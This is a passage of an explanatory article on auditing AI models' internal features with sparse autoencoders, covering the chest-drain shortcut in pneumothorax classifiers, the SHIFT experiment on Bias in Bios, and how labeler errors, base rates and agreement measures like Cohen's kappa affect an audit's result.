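# Judging whether a model's internal feature is the intended one when the overseer lacks domain expertise

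## How a model's internal features are audited, and where judgement enters

A feature-level audit examines an AI model's internal activity as well as its answers. Auditors do this because a model can give right answers for a wrong reason, and a test that only marks the answers may not show it. The auditor first breaks the internal activity down into features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a neural network whose activity tracks some property of the input, such as a topic in a text or an object in an image. The auditor then finds the features that drive the model's decisions and judges whether the model ought to be using them.

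Judging whether a model ought to use a feature usually requires knowledge of a subject such as medicine, law or biology more than knowledge of neural networks. The labeler, the person or AI that makes this judgement, may know little about the subject. The overseer, who is responsible for the audit's verdict, may also know little about it. The problem is deciding when to trust a verdict on a feature even though the labeler does not know the subject.

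### Features and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a neural network turns the input into a long list of numbers, its activations. A neuron is one number in this list. Inspecting single neurons works badly because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, as the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Researchers can get around this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a small example using a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business and science. The layer they chose produces 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their SAE has 6,144 features, of which only 8 may be active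 on any one token. One feature turned out to be active on sports statistics, although the SAE was trained without labels.

In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the SAE splits an activation vector x as follows:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is active on this input. For nearly all features, fᵢ(x) is zero. The vector b is the same for every input, and the error ε(x) is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training reduces the error, while a second term in the objective, or a fixed cap like the limit of 8 above, keeps the number of active features small.

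The error matters for an audit because a labeler never sees that part of the model's activity, however well they know the subject. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on a small language model, the error was 1–15% of the variance in x.

### The five steps of an audit

In most audits, the auditors find the features, rank them, describe them, judge their relevance, and then either edit the model or clear it.

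To find the features, an auditor trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one or more layers of the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* for a classifier that looks for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They obtained 12,288 features.

No one can read through that many, so the auditor ranks them, ideally by their causal effect on the output. The basic tool is ablation, which means switching a feature off to see what changes. If m(x) is a number that summarises the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct label, the effect of feature i on input x is

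m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. An estimate that needs less computation is −fᵢ(x)·∂m/∂fᵢ, the feature's activity times the slope of the output with respect to it, with the sign reversed because the feature is being removed. The two methods can rank features very similarly. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) audited a model that reads hospital discharge notes and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days. On 30 documents, the rankings from the slope-based estimate and exact ablation had a correlation of 0.976.

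Some auditors rank features by association instead. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 features whose activity best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without, and Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by how often the model assigns a given label to the texts that activate them. This is simple, but a feature can correlate with a label even if the model doesn't use that feature.

Next, the labeler describes each feature on the shortlist, relying mostly on activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" tracks mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" tracks spelling mistakes. The answer to "what does this feature respond to?" is a description judgement. Kim and colleagues point out that there is no answer key for it, because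 no one designed the features. But a description can be used to predict when a feature will be active. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a system that searches medical texts, gave five medical experts written descriptions of features and asked them whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so accuracy is probably lower for the rest.

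The fourth step is the relevance judgement, which decides whether the model should use this feature for this task. The usual account of interpretability research leaves this step out. Sharkey and colleagues divide that research into taking a network apart, describing the parts and testing the descriptions, and a researcher can do all three perfectly without asking whether the network ought to work that way. Mu and Chen had an AI labeler examine a feature's ten strongest contexts and produce two separate outputs, a short description and a judgement of whether the concept was related to 30-day mortality. They marked a feature for removal only if three independent runs all labeled it both a formatting or de-identification artifact and unrelated to mortality. Blocking artifact features improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse,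 so the verdicts were informative. However, all their notes came from one institution, so the result doesn't show whether the same features would be useless or harmful elsewhere.

In the last step, the overseer clears the model if every influential feature is intended, meaning one the model is supposed to rely on. Otherwise the overseer can permanently ablate the unintended features, as in SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues in which a person picks out the irrelevant ones. Mu and Chen subtract the unwanted terms fᵢ(x)·vᵢ from x while they fine-tune the rest of the model, and leave everything else in x, including the error, unchanged. Fel and colleagues retrain the classifier with a penalty on how much its output depends on the unwanted directions. None of these methods checks the verdict, so if the labeler mistook a sign of disease for an artifact, the edit removes the sign of disease.

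### The chest drain

Pneumothorax shows how much the two judgements can differ. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that is clearly visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network that detects the condition. Many of the cases it missed were patients without a drain. They then measured the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure of 0.87 looked respectable because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, but the network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger.

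If an audit finds a feature for the drain, a lay labeler can make the description judgement. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging marked chest drains on X-rays. They read two articles about what drains look like, worked independently, then reviewed the images they disagreed on and discarded those they could not settle. They labeled images rather than features, but the skill is much the same. Their labels were good enough to reproduce the radiologist's finding on a different set of X-rays, with an AUC of 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

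Looking more closely at the tube does not help with the relevance judgement, which depends on knowing that the doctor inserts the tube after the diagnosis. No activating example contains this fact. Without it, a lay labeler who notices the tube in most pneumothorax images might well conclude that it is an excellent sign of pneumothorax, which is correct as a statement about the data.

Fel and colleagues ran this case with an AI labeler, Claude Opus 5.5. They showed it the five X-rays that most activated each of the 120 shortlisted features, with the active area highlighted. In one prompt, they told it that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked it to rate, among other things, how specifically the feature marked a tube or line. In another, they did not mention drains and asked it to rate how far the marked structure was a spurious cue. Feature 216, which marked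 an oblique tube crossing the lung, scored 10 out of 10 on the tube question and 9 out of 10 on the spurious cue question.

The AI labeler judged this feature's relevance correctly, but the second prompt already contained much of the domain expertise. The prompt included medical devices among its examples of spurious cues and listed real evidence of a pneumothorax, such as the visible edge of the collapsed lung. The team could not have written such a prompt for a condition that none of them understood.

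The edit that followed worked well. Fel and colleagues had trained the classifier on data in which the drain predicted the label perfectly, and its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of drain and disease was 33.3%. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and several variants of retraining with penalties based on the labeler's choices matched or beat that figure. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so a single patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points. The accuracy also reflects the combined effect of the dozens of features the labeler selected, so a few wrong verdicts among them could go unnoticed.

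The drain problem persists in newer kinds of model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the model was more confident that one was present if the image showed a drain.

### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for any correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed how machine learning researchers use the term and found that very few rely on the causal definition. Researchers object to a cue because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm.

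A feature can pass on one of these grounds and fail on others, as the drain does. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their classifiers on X-rays from a different institution, cases with drains were still easier to classify than cases without them, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.66. Judged only on new data, the drain looks like a sound cue, because doctors at both institutions treat the condition in the same way. It fails on relevance and harm, but an overseer has to know what the classifier is for to see that.

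Other cues help predict disease at some hospitals but not at others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Networks identified which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether the uneven rates could cause such a gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. A tenfold difference between the sites raised scores on the pooled hospitals, but the gain did not carry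 over to Indiana. The cue was therefore informative about a patient's risk within the two original hospitals but not in Indiana. A labeler who sees a feature for, say, the lettering in the corner of an image cannot judge whether it is relevant without knowing where the model will be used.

Whether a feature is valid depends as much on the model's purpose as on where the feature appears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for shortcuts in exam-style questions about medical images. They did not count devices as invalid by default, since some questions require the examinee to find a chest tube. Validity is even harder to judge in clinical text. In Mu and Chen's model, one of the strongest features pushing towards a prediction of death was palliative care, which they regard as clinically plausible evidence. Like a chest tube, palliative care is a response to illness rather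 than the illness itself. Using it is probably fine for a model that estimates risk from a finished discharge note, but a model meant to spot dying patients before their doctors do would be relying on the doctors' own judgement. Sometimes auditors cannot decide whether a feature is valid. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes a procedure that suppresses phrases about going home, because they can leak the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Some of the same phrases may record legitimate clinical planning, and the procedure does not fully separate the two.

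### Two kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the model works on. Interpretability expertise is knowledge of how models work and how the tools for examining them go wrong. Training the SAE, ranking its features and editing the model require interpretability expertise. Describing a feature requires some of both, and the balance depends on the material. Most people can recognise a tube or a misspelt word, but fewer can recognise a deep sulcus, a sign of pneumothorax on an X-ray. Judging a feature's relevance mainly requires domain expertise, along with knowledge of how the data was produced and where the model will be used.

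An "expert" in these studies can be an expert in interpretability or in the model's subject area. Kerrigan and colleagues tested their tool with five experts, all doctoral students working on interpretability or explainability, and Kim and colleagues designed theirs for interpretability researchers. The five experts in *Explanations that Transfer* had medical training, but they used it to describe features, not to judge their relevance. The radiologist who noticed the network's reliance on the chest drain did judge relevance, but from the network's mistakes, without seeing any features.

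A subject expert can also go wrong by not knowing how SAEs behave. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and Kim and colleagues warn that the split can be arbitrary even when each feature looks clean on its own. In the audit by Fel and colleagues, the AI labeler classified 24 of the 120 features as drains or tubes. A radiologist who examined and rejected only Feature 216 would have left the other 23 in place.

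## Removing features that a person judges irrelevant: the SHIFT experiment

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues published in 2024, is the clearest example of an audit that rests on relevance judgements. A person examines the features that drive a classifier, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and switches those off. The person has no labels that would reveal the spurious cue, so the result depends directly on how good their judgements are.

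Most other methods for removing a spurious cue need labeled examples in which the cue doesn't match the right answer, such as X-rays of pneumothorax patients without a drain. Sometimes no one has such examples. All the positive cases may come from one hospital and all the negative ones from another. Or the labels may record what human raters approved of, so that "the rater approves" and "the answer is good" fit the training data equally well. Marks and colleagues also had a principled reason to involve a person. A signal can predict the labels perfectly and still be a problem because no one intended the model to use it. Statistics on the training data cannot reveal this, but a person who examines the feature may notice it.

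### The four steps

The auditor starts with a classifier, its labeled training data, and SAEs for the layers of the underlying model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the features above a threshold.
2. Read each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
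4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still switched off.

The measure in step 1 is the effect of setting a feature to zero, which Marks and colleagues call its indirect effect (IE). As the output measure m(x) they use −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y for the text x. The indirect effect of feature i is therefore

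IEᵢ(x) = log C(y|x) − log C(y|x with fᵢ set to 0)

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and ablating a feature lowers this to 0.6. The indirect effect is then log 0.9 − log 0.6, or about 0.41. A positive value means the feature helped the classifier match the training label, but the feature may still be unintended, because a spurious cue that predicts the labels perfectly helps just as much. Step 1 therefore lists influential features, both intended and unintended, and only step 2 separates them.

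A feature can be active on many words of a text, so Marks and colleagues added up its effects over the words and then averaged over texts. The simple slope-based estimate turned out to be too low for some early parts of the network. They therefore measured the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value, which costs more but follows the curve better:

IEᵢ(x) ≈ −fᵢ(x) · (average of ∂m/∂fᵢ at αfᵢ(x), for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9)

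### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The task was to tell professors from nurses. They used only male professors and female nurses for training, and called this the ambiguous set because a classifier can get every answer right by using profession, gender or any mixture of the two. The test set was balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender was thus a planted cue, one that researchers put into the training data so that they know the right verdict.

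The researchers built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. They left the language model unchanged, averaged its activations over all the words of each biography, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. Step 1 then yielded 67 features.

They read all 67 features themselves, looking at the passages and words that activated each one most strongly and at the words that became more or less likely when they ablated it. The passages came from The Pile, a large collection of general text, and not from the biographies. This probably made the features easier to interpret, because the women and the nurses in the training biographies are the same people, whereas general text contains plenty of women who are not nurses.

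The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and kept 12. One feature they removed was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. One they kept was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names.

All the accuracies below are percentages on the balanced set. The worst group is whichever of the four groups had the lowest profession accuracy.

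| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ambiguous set | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with hidden labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with hidden labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT: ablating the 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
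| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%. The original classifier scored 87.4%, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. Ablating the 55 features reduced gender accuracy to 54.0% and raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%. Retraining on the ambiguous set then raised profession accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as the 93.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data. The retraining data still contained only male professors and female nurses, but with most of the gender information removed, the classifier had to rely on other information.

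A little algebra shows where the change happened. Let a be the profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, for whom gender gives the right answer, and let c be the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, for whom it gives the wrong one. Then

profession accuracy = (a + c)/2 and gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c)/2

Solving for the original classifier gives a = 99.3% and c = 24.5%. These become 92.5% and 84.5% after the ablation, and 95.1% and 91.1% after retraining. The edit made the classifier slightly worse on people who fit the stereotype, because gender had been an easy way to classify them correctly, and much better on everyone else.

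For the concept bottleneck in the table, the researchers listed 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "surgery", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and gave the classifier only scores for how closely a biography matched each word. This method also needs a person's judgement, but the person has to name the intended concepts in advance. In SHIFT they only have to recognise them on a list, which is usually easier for someone who does not know the subject well.

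### The feature skyline

Marks and colleagues tested the quality of their verdicts by comparing them with what they called the feature skyline. From the same 67 features, they ablated the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, where gender and profession are uncorrelated. Choosing features this way requires labels that a real overseer would not have. The name suggests an upper limit. If people without the labels do as well as a procedure that uses them, their judgements must have captured much of the same information.

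Profession accuracy was 88.5% in both cases, and gender accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Marks and colleagues concluded that their judgements were highly informative, which seems right. However, the comparison is less demanding than it looks, because any two sets of 55 features from a list of 67 share at least 43, so the reader and the skyline could disagree about at most 12 of their 55 choices. The similar scores show that the 12 features the reader kept were reasonable choices, but not that each of the 67 verdicts was correct. A harder test would be to keep 12 random features from the same list and measure how much worse the classifier became.

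The researchers later ablated 55 random SAE features, and profession accuracy stayed at 61.8%. This confirms that the ablation has to remove the right features. It is weaker evidence about the person's reading of the features, because very few SAE features influence this classifier, and a random choice from the full set would miss nearly all of them.

The skyline's worst-group score of 62.9%, which is below the human readers' 76.0%, is doubtful. By the same algebra as before, the skyline's other two scores imply an average of 92.8% on the two groups that fit the stereotype and 84.2% on the two that do not. If one group in either pair had scored 62.9%, the other would have needed more than 100% to reach the pair's average. With four groups of equal size, at least one of the skyline's three published scores must be wrong.

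The skyline is not a true upper limit either, because it ranks features by how much they help to predict gender, and some of those features may also help to predict profession. It did beat the human choice on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The researchers judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant, and ablating them raised profession accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, while the skyline reached 80.8%. Retraining after the human choice raised accuracy to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data. The researchers kept only three features, which is close to removing every feature on the list, and much of the final improvement came from retraining.

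### Why the judging was easy

Almost anyone could have made these judgements, because describing a feature and judging its relevance both took only everyday knowledge. A reader who sees a feature that is active on "she" and "her" knows what it responds to, and also knows that a man can be a nurse. But judging the relevance of a chest drain takes medical knowledge.

The readers who carried out step 2 also had an unusual advantage. They had built the training set, so they knew before they opened the first feature that gender was the cue to look for. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a reader without that knowledge would have concluded, even though Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works without knowing the unintended signals in advance, and none of its four steps requires knowing them.

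No second group of readers repeated the relevance judgements. In a separate task, described in an appendix to the paper, other people wrote a description of each feature and rated how interpretable it was from 0 to 100. The most influential features in the biographies task averaged 81.5, against 52.8 for SAE features chosen at random and 36.0 for the most influential neurons. These raters, called crowdworkers in the paper, came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they had more interpretability expertise than the public. Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of people to disagree more. They also noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammar, such as "plural nouns". Habits like this can lead readers to the wrong description even when a feature needs no special knowledge to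 understand.

The description judgement failed when the researchers tried to apply SHIFT to single neurons. They gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on words with capital letters or numbers, and they could not tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession. Expertise would not have helped, since there was no recognisable concept to judge. Hidden labels did not help much either (75.5% in the table).

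A further criticism of the task comes from *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum that examined which of the 55 ablated features were responsible for the result. Ten of them came from the embedding, the model's first stage, where each token is represented without any information from its neighbours. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Someone who judges an embedding feature is in effect reading a short list of words and deciding whether they are about gender.

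The post then showed that the same repair is possible without using features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same method gave only 86.5%. On a different model, a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the deletions.

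This result weakens the case for SHIFT as a practical tool more than it weakens the idea behind it. To delete gendered words, someone must already suspect that gender is the problem, while a person reading through a list of features might discover it. The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. The experiment shows that people can recognise an irrelevant cue when it consists of familiar words. It provides little evidence about whether an overseer without domain expertise could recognise cues that a model assembles from many parts of the input, or cues that only a specialist would know to be irrelevant.

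### What later studies put in the reader's place

Reading features takes time, and two people may reach different verdicts, so researchers who built on SHIFT soon looked for ways to do without the human reader. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into an automatic test of how good an SAE is. The idea is that a better SAE separates gender from profession more cleanly, so that ablating the gender features does less damage. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

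S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the profession accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. Before retraining, the original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the reader in two ways. In one version, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw five passages that activated the feature and five words that the feature made more likely. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept. Its agreement with the researchers' own labels was only moderate, even after they had adjusted the prompt to improve it. The other version has no reader at all. The researchers train a second classifier to predict gender from the hidden labels and rank the features by

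(vᵢ · P) × (average of fᵢ on one gender − average of fᵢ on the other)

where vᵢ is the feature's direction and P is the list of weights in the gender classifier. A feature ranks high if it differs between men and women and also pushes the gender classifier's answer. The top features on this list are the ones to ablate, just as in the feature skyline.

SAE scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, and Karvonen and colleagues considered the version based on hidden labels a good and much faster substitute. This is reasonable for comparing SAEs, but two procedures can rank SAEs similarly and still disagree about many individual features. The substitution also removes the part of SHIFT that matters most to an overseer, who has no hidden labels and must interpret each feature to judge whether it is relevant.

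Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, also used the feature skyline in place of human judgement, but their aim was to show that an SAE with extra training on text from one subject captures rare concepts that a general SAE misses. They started from five biographies, retrieved similar text from The Pile, and trained their SAEs further on it. Then they ran SHIFT on the professors and nurses, tried ablating from 1 to 200 features, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a separate set of biographies. Before retraining the classifier, they reached 90.2% accuracy on profession and 88.5% on the worst group with the specialised SAEs, against 88.5% and 76.0% with the general ones.

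The figures for the general SAEs match, to the decimal, those that Marks and colleagues obtained by reading features themselves. If Muhamed and colleagues reused those figures, they compared features chosen with labels to features chosen by people, and some of the gain may come from the labels. Specialised SAEs would still be useful for auditing a medical model, for example, because they may have a feature for a rare condition where a general SAE has none. But a rare medical concept is also harder for a lay labeler to recognise, and an experiment with hidden labels cannot measure this difficulty.

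Mueller, who co-wrote the SHIFT paper, later studied a case where the same information is legitimate for one task but not for another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to stop the language model Gemma-2-9B from assuming a person's profession from their race or gender without damaging its ability to recognise what a name suggests about them. They chose which features to ablate by scoring each feature on either its estimated effect on the output or its correlation with the bias. Selecting by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and left name recognition intact, while selecting by correlation worked better for bias about education. A person still had to decide beforehand which behaviour counted as bias, but judging outputs is easier than judging each feature.

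Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, moves the ablation into training by turning off unwanted features while the model learns its new task. Mu and Chen describe it as a way to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias, and their own method applies the same principle to hospital notes. Of SHIFT's successors, theirs is the clearest case in which judging relevance requires domain expertise. Like Fel and colleagues, they gave those judgements to a language model.

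In SHIFT, the reader judges only features with a measured effect on the classifier, whereas Mu and Chen remove every feature that the language model labels as an artifact, however weak its influence. They argue that even a weak artifact can reflect the habits of one institution and mislead the model elsewhere. This is a sensible precaution, but their SAEs have 8,192 features or more, far too many for a doctor to review carefully. The language model's mistakes also take effect on features that no one would have thought worth checking.

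One safeguard guards against invented medical facts. The language model proposes keywords for a feature, the system looks these up in ICD-10, a standard list of diagnosis codes, and the model may choose only from the codes that the search returns. The description therefore refers to real diagnoses, but the safeguard does not check the relevance judgement, because a feature can match a real diagnosis and still be the wrong basis for a prediction.

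The test cases have limited what researchers could learn about human judgement. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* lists the pairs of concepts that earlier studies tried to separate: gender and profession, a review's sentiment and its product type, and being Tokyo and being a city in Asia. Any adult can tell these apart, so these studies could not have found a difference between experts and lay people even if they had compared the two. The post recommends harder pairs, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it flatters the user. Marks himself expects the reading step to fail when the choice is between a feature for "true" and one for "believed by smart humans".

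## How labeling errors and disagreement change an audit's result

When an auditor edits a model based on a labeler's judgements of which features are relevant, each wrong judgement becomes a wrong edit. The labeler may keep a spurious feature or remove a legitimate one. Sensitivity is the share of spurious features that the labeler flags, and specificity is the share of legitimate features that the labeler keeps.

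Sensitivity and specificity mean little separately, because someone who flags every feature has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and someone who flags nothing has the reverse. A labeler who doesn't know the subject may tend towards either extreme, flagging any feature that looks unfamiliar or accepting any feature that predicts the label.

The table shows what two imaginary labelers would do on average in an audit with 55 spurious features and 12 relevant ones. This is the same split that the SHIFT readers made of their 67 features.

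| Sensitivity and specificity | Spurious features left in | Relevant features lost | Spurious share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 5.5 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.6 each | 22 | 4.8 | 75% |

Before the audit, 82% of the features were spurious. The weaker labeler removed 33 of them, but 75% of the remaining features were still spurious because the labeler also removed many of the relevant ones.

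Missing a spurious feature and losing a relevant one also have different consequences. If the auditor retrains the classifier on the same data, the missed spurious feature still predicts the labels, so training can make the classifier rely on it more. Losing a relevant feature does little harm if other features carry the same information, but a lot if it was the only feature for, say, a rare sign of disease.

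### Base rates

How far an overseer can trust a single verdict depends on the base rate, the share of features that are spurious to begin with. If the base rate is π, the sensitivity s and the specificity c, the share of flagged features that really are spurious is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Suppose that 13.8% of features are spurious, a rate taken from a study of lay labelers that the next section describes, and that the labeler has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Out of 1,000 features, 138 are spurious, and the labeler flags about 110 of them. The labeler also flags about 86 of the 862 legitimate features. Only 56% of the flagged features are spurious, so an overseer who deletes them all loses about four legitimate features for every five spurious ones removed. Decisions to keep a feature are much safer, since only about 3% of the kept features are spurious.

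With 55 spurious features and 12 relevant ones, 97% of the features flagged by the same labeler would be spurious, but so would half of the kept ones. An overseer with only a few hours of a specialist's time should therefore use them to check the flagged features when spurious ones are rare, and the kept features when spurious ones are common.

### When the number of features misleads

Sensitivity and specificity count every feature equally, but features differ greatly in how much they affect the output. Imagine ten spurious features, one of which carries 60% of their combined effect. A labeler who misses only that one has a sensitivity of 0.9 and leaves most of the problem in place. A labeler who catches only that one has a sensitivity of 0.1 and removes most of it. A better measure would weight each feature by its effect:

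weighted sensitivity = (total effect of the spurious features flagged) / (total effect of all spurious features)

This assumes that the effects are additive, which they often aren't. In the SHIFT experiment, the ten embedding features and the other 45 that the readers removed largely duplicated each other, so a reader who had missed either group would have lost little overall accuracy.

A model can also spread one cue over many units, none of which matters much alone. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a small image classifier with 224 filters, units that each respond to a visual pattern. For each of ten classes, such as "dog" or "ship", they switched off the filters most strongly associated with it and measured how many correctly classified images the network then got wrong. Switching off three filters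 lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points more than switching off three random ones. The difference was 25.3 points with five filters and 34.7 with eight, though for deer it was only 4.7 points with eight. These filters were legitimate, but the same would apply to a spurious cue. If a labeler found only three of the eight filters, switching those off would remove about a third of the effect of switching off all eight.

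Arbitrary splits between features cause a similar problem. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. If the overseer wanted the model to ignore the prefix, flagging the first feature would miss "state", the prefix's most common case.

### Measuring agreement

Sensitivity and specificity require an answer key, and for most features no one has one. Researchers therefore often measure whether labelers agree with each other. Raw agreement is a poor measure because labelers who are guessing also agree some of the time, which, as McHugh recounts, is why the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in the 1960s. Cohen's kappa is

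κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two labelers each flag 10 of 100 features, with 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so p_o is 0.90. Two people who each flagged 10% of features at random would both flag a feature 1% of the time and both leave it unflagged 81% of the time, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The labelers agree on 90% of all features but on only a third of the 15 that either of them flagged.

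Kappa also depends on the base rate. If each labeler had flagged 50 features and they still agreed on 90, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. *SpecEval* (2025) reported a low kappa when people judged whether AI models' answers followed written rules, and attributed it to most answers following the rules.

Kappa tends to be higher when researchers choose a balanced sample of clear cases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between an AI judge and an automatic rule for deciding whether a feature has a recognisable meaning. Half of the features in each sample had passed all three of the rule's criteria and half had failed all three, so there were no borderline cases. A judge that agrees with the rule on 91.5% of each kind would score 0.83 on such a sample. If only 13.8% of the features passed, the same judge would score 0.70, and including borderline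 features would probably lower kappa further.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

Another measure for ratings is the intraclass correlation, which compares real differences between the items with all the variation in the scores:

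ICC = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) classes reliability as poor when the coefficient is below 0.5 and excellent when it is above 0.9. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, the "consistency" version of the coefficient ignores the difference, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as error. The paper also warns that a low value need not mean that the raters are bad, because if the items are all of similar quality, there is little true variance to detect.

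### How well people agree about features

Few studies have measured how well people agree when they judge features, and the main ones measured agreement about descriptions or explanations. None of the three below examined whether a model should use a feature for its task.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. A feature might be active on "cat" and "kitten", for example, and promote words such as "cute". Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated from 1 to 5 how plausible the agent's stated connection was for each of 40 features, without seeing the agent's scores or each other's. Their weighted kappa was 0.841, and 92.5% of their ratings were within a point of each other. When the team counted a rating of 4 or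 5 as a pass, the two researchers agreed on 37 of the 40 features (kappa 0.826).

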